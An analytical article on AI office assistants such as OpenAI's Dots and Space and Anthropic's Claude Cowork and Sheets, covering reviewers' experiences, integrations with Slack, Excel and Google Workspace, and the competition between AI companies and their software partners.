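Shipper tested Dots for several days before the September launch. His Dot read his email, used Slack and sorted incoming requests so he could handle them without opening his inbox. While he was rescheduling a flight, it warned him that the new time conflicted with an unread meeting request in Slack. He would have found the conflict himself only if he had checked Slack at the right moment, so the Dot did more than save him from switching between applications.

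The Dot became the main way he used ChatGPT, but he thought it was too buggy to recommend. It lost messages, had trouble with permissions and often couldn't connect to the browser inside ChatGPT. He and the Dot also got confused about where it should work, because it could use its own computer, the browser in his main conversation or a separate conversation it had started. Although he had fewer applications to watch, he had to look in more places within ChatGPT.

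Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, had a similar experience. He used his Dot more and more in the days after the launch and thought it asked for access to his tools at a comfortable pace. But each user can have only one Dot, with one continuous conversation, so his topics got mixed up. Search did not cover that conversation, so he had to scroll back to find earlier answers. He moved larger projects into separate Codex conversations and written work into Space, which he found a bit buggy.

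Using separate applications at least keeps different kinds of work apart. People know to look for a client's message in their inbox and a budget in Excel. Voorhees wanted several Dots for much the same reason, to separate his personal tasks from his work and one project from another. OpenAI has said it plans to allow this.

The reviewers were happier with Space as a place to write. Shipper wrote his review there and said the obvious benefit was no longer switching windows between ChatGPT and a program like Notion. It also seemed an easy replacement for Proof, his old document editor. Barlow liked Space in November until he had to leave what he was doing and go back to the chat to make a presentation, even though both tools were in one product from one company.

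All three write about technology for a living, so they are more patient with unfinished software than most office workers. Shipper and Voorhees published within days of the launch, and OpenAI may have fixed some of the faults since. Their reports are good evidence that an agent can quickly become a habit, but not that it saves time overall.

Both men made a habit of using an agent that worked in other services for them, mostly without showing those services' interfaces. This was different from the feature OpenAI had introduced a year earlier. If working through an agent becomes the usual way to work, people will need a partner's panel mainly to check something, approve it or make a change by hand.

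### Customers' accounts and usage data

The companies' own evidence is more positive and less detailed. On its *Claude Cowork* sales page, Anthropic quotes a customer who now writes down an idea and lets Claude investigate it and build a document. Another customer says of a marketing team that scheduled tasks are "taking busywork off their plates". OpenAI says its own sales team has more time for customers because a workspace agent combines call notes with research, assesses new customers and puts draft emails in each salesperson's inbox.

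The OpenAI example resembles the salesperson's meeting and covers at least three of her steps. But the companies selected these accounts to sell their products. The accounts also include no before-and-after times, so a reader can't tell whether the teams saved five minutes a week or five hours.

Employers may be able to find out more about their own staff. Since May, OpenAI's analytics have shown administrators how much employees use connectors. In September, Anthropic began testing reports for Enterprise customers on what work a team does with Claude, what it costs and where people have difficulty. Both tools measure only what happens in the assistant, so an employer that wants to know whether people open Excel less often would also need records from their computers.

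A fair test would give the assistant to some members of a team and not to others, and compare how long each group takes to finish the same work to the same standard. Counting switches alone could mislead, because an employee who accepts the assistant's work without checking it would switch applications least.

### Assistants inside other programs

People could avoid switching between applications by talking to an assistant in Slack, Teams, Excel or Gmail instead of in ChatGPT or Claude. Many already spend the day in those programs, and the companies that make them want users to stay.

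#### Slack and Teams

Since June, Team and Enterprise customers have been able to tag Claude in a Slack conversation and give it a task. OpenAI's workspace agents also run in Slack, and since late May they have been able to answer relevant follow-up messages without being tagged again. Holt reported in September, in *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* (2026), that ChatGPT was coming to Slack and Microsoft Teams. Users can also reach their Dot in Slack, in Teams or by text message, according to OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of its launch post.

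This may be the most convenient arrangement for the salesperson. Her colleagues are already in Slack, so she can ask for the client's figures in the same conversation where they are discussing the client, and everyone there sees the answer.

It also suits Salesforce, which owns Slack. Salesforce can supply its data to Claude and ChatGPT while keeping daily conversation in Slack. But if people see Salesforce's data only in ChatGPT's answers, Salesforce's own interface will matter less to them, and a cheaper database may start to look good enough.

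#### Microsoft and Google

OpenAI's sidebar for Excel and Google Sheets has been available to Business customers worldwide since May 2026. It can use apps connected to the user's ChatGPT account, so someone working on a budget can bring in figures from another service without leaving the file.

Anthropic has tried to make switching easier where people can't avoid it. Since March, its Excel and PowerPoint add-ins have shared the full conversation. After the salesperson works out a forecast with Claude in Excel, she still has to switch to PowerPoint herself, but she doesn't have to explain the forecast to Claude again.

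Google has an advantage here because it runs the email, the file storage and the assistant. Gemini can work across Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets and Slides. In April, Google added Workspace Intelligence, which connects the data in these programs to Gemini's agents, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI ships workspace agents to let teams build shared AI assistants*. An office that uses only Google's programs may therefore have less reason to connect them to ChatGPT or Claude.

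According to InternetUA, OpenAI was a close partner of Microsoft from early on but is now moving into Microsoft's main business, office software. Microsoft and Salesforce have also released many AI products of their own over the past year. OpenAI still works with Microsoft, and lets businesses bring specialised Dots into Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents. This lets Microsoft keep some control over agents in its customers' offices even when OpenAI makes them.

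### What still needs the original program

An agent can do only what its access allows. Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector can't post in Teams, so users have to answer messages there themselves or use another route. Anthropic doesn't say whether this was its own choice or Microsoft's. Some OpenAI functions in Outlook need approval from the customer's Microsoft administrator, and Salesforce decides which organisations can use its beta plugin in Claude.

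A company that competes with the assistants can go further and refuse access, as Amazon did with its product data before it made a deal with OpenAI. Agents that use a browser make a refusal harder to enforce, because they can open the same web pages as the user. But browsing is a poor substitute for a proper connection. Shipper found that when a Dot edited a Google Docs file through its browser, the changes appeared very slowly.

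The assistants' own tools also can't do some work yet. Claude Sheets currently handles basic work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Adds Shared Team Tools as Claude Data Leaves Beta* (2026). That is enough for a salesperson who wants a list of clients with a total at the bottom, but an accountant with a workbook that has grown over ten years probably needs Excel. Voorhees likewise compared a page in Space to a rudimentary Notion document.

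The gap may close, since both companies are adding functions quickly. But the heaviest users of a specialist program may be the last to stop switching between applications, even if they complain about it most. They are likely to use the program's least common functions, so they have the most to lose if the replacement lacks one.

The assistant is most likely to replace switching to a program when the user opens it only occasionally and someone else in the office knows it well. The salesperson, for example, may open Salesforce only to look up a phone number or change a date. She has learned just enough of it to do this, and a one-line request to the assistant can replace nearly everything she does there.

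### Partners that are also competitors

Anthropic released Claude Sheets and Claude Whiteboards, which overlap with some partners' products, the same day it let partners open their whole applications in Claude. OpenAI had done something similar in September, when it announced plugin extensions and Space at the same conference.

| Assistant's own tool | Partners with overlapping products |
|---|---|
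| Claude Whiteboards | Figma, with FigJam; Asana and monday.com, for plans with timelines |
| Claude Sheets | Smartsheet |
| Claude Data | Amplitude and Hex |
| Claude Slides and ChatGPT Slides | Canva |
| Space and Pages in ChatGPT | Notion, Google Drive, Box and Dropbox |

The overlap is only partial. Amplitude, for example, collects a company's data as well as charting it, and Claude Data needs sources like that. Anthropic therefore has some grounds to say that its tools make a partner's data more useful. The partner may disagree if customers start paying only for the data and stop using its charts.

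One advantage Anthropic and OpenAI have over their partners is that their own tools need no connection. A user who has never connected Figma can ask Claude for a whiteboard and get one right away. Anthropic has promised that Claude will prefer a connected service's interface to visuals it generates itself, but that doesn't help a service the user hasn't connected, and it is unclear whether the promise covers a choice between FigJam and Claude Whiteboards.

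The other advantage is speed. Google built Docs for people, who type one character at a time and look at the screen. OpenAI designed Pages for both people and agents from the beginning, and Shipper noticed none of the delay he saw in Google Docs. Partners can reduce this difference by offering direct functions through an MCP server, so that agents don't have to click through the interface. But the better those functions are, the less reason anyone has to look at the partner's own interface.

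Partners have the advantage of already holding years of a customer's files, in programs the customer's colleagues know. They can also serve both assistants, while a document in Space is of little use to a colleague who works in Claude. A company that expects to change assistants in a year or two therefore has a good reason to keep its documents in a program that isn't tied to one assistant.

Notion's full editor opens in Claude, ChatGPT can read and change Notion pages, and Notion's customers can use their ChatGPT subscriptions inside Notion. Shipper also lists Notion among the programs that Space is meant to replace. If Notion withdrew from ChatGPT, its customers would have to go back to switching windows between the two, and that inconvenience might lead them to try Space.
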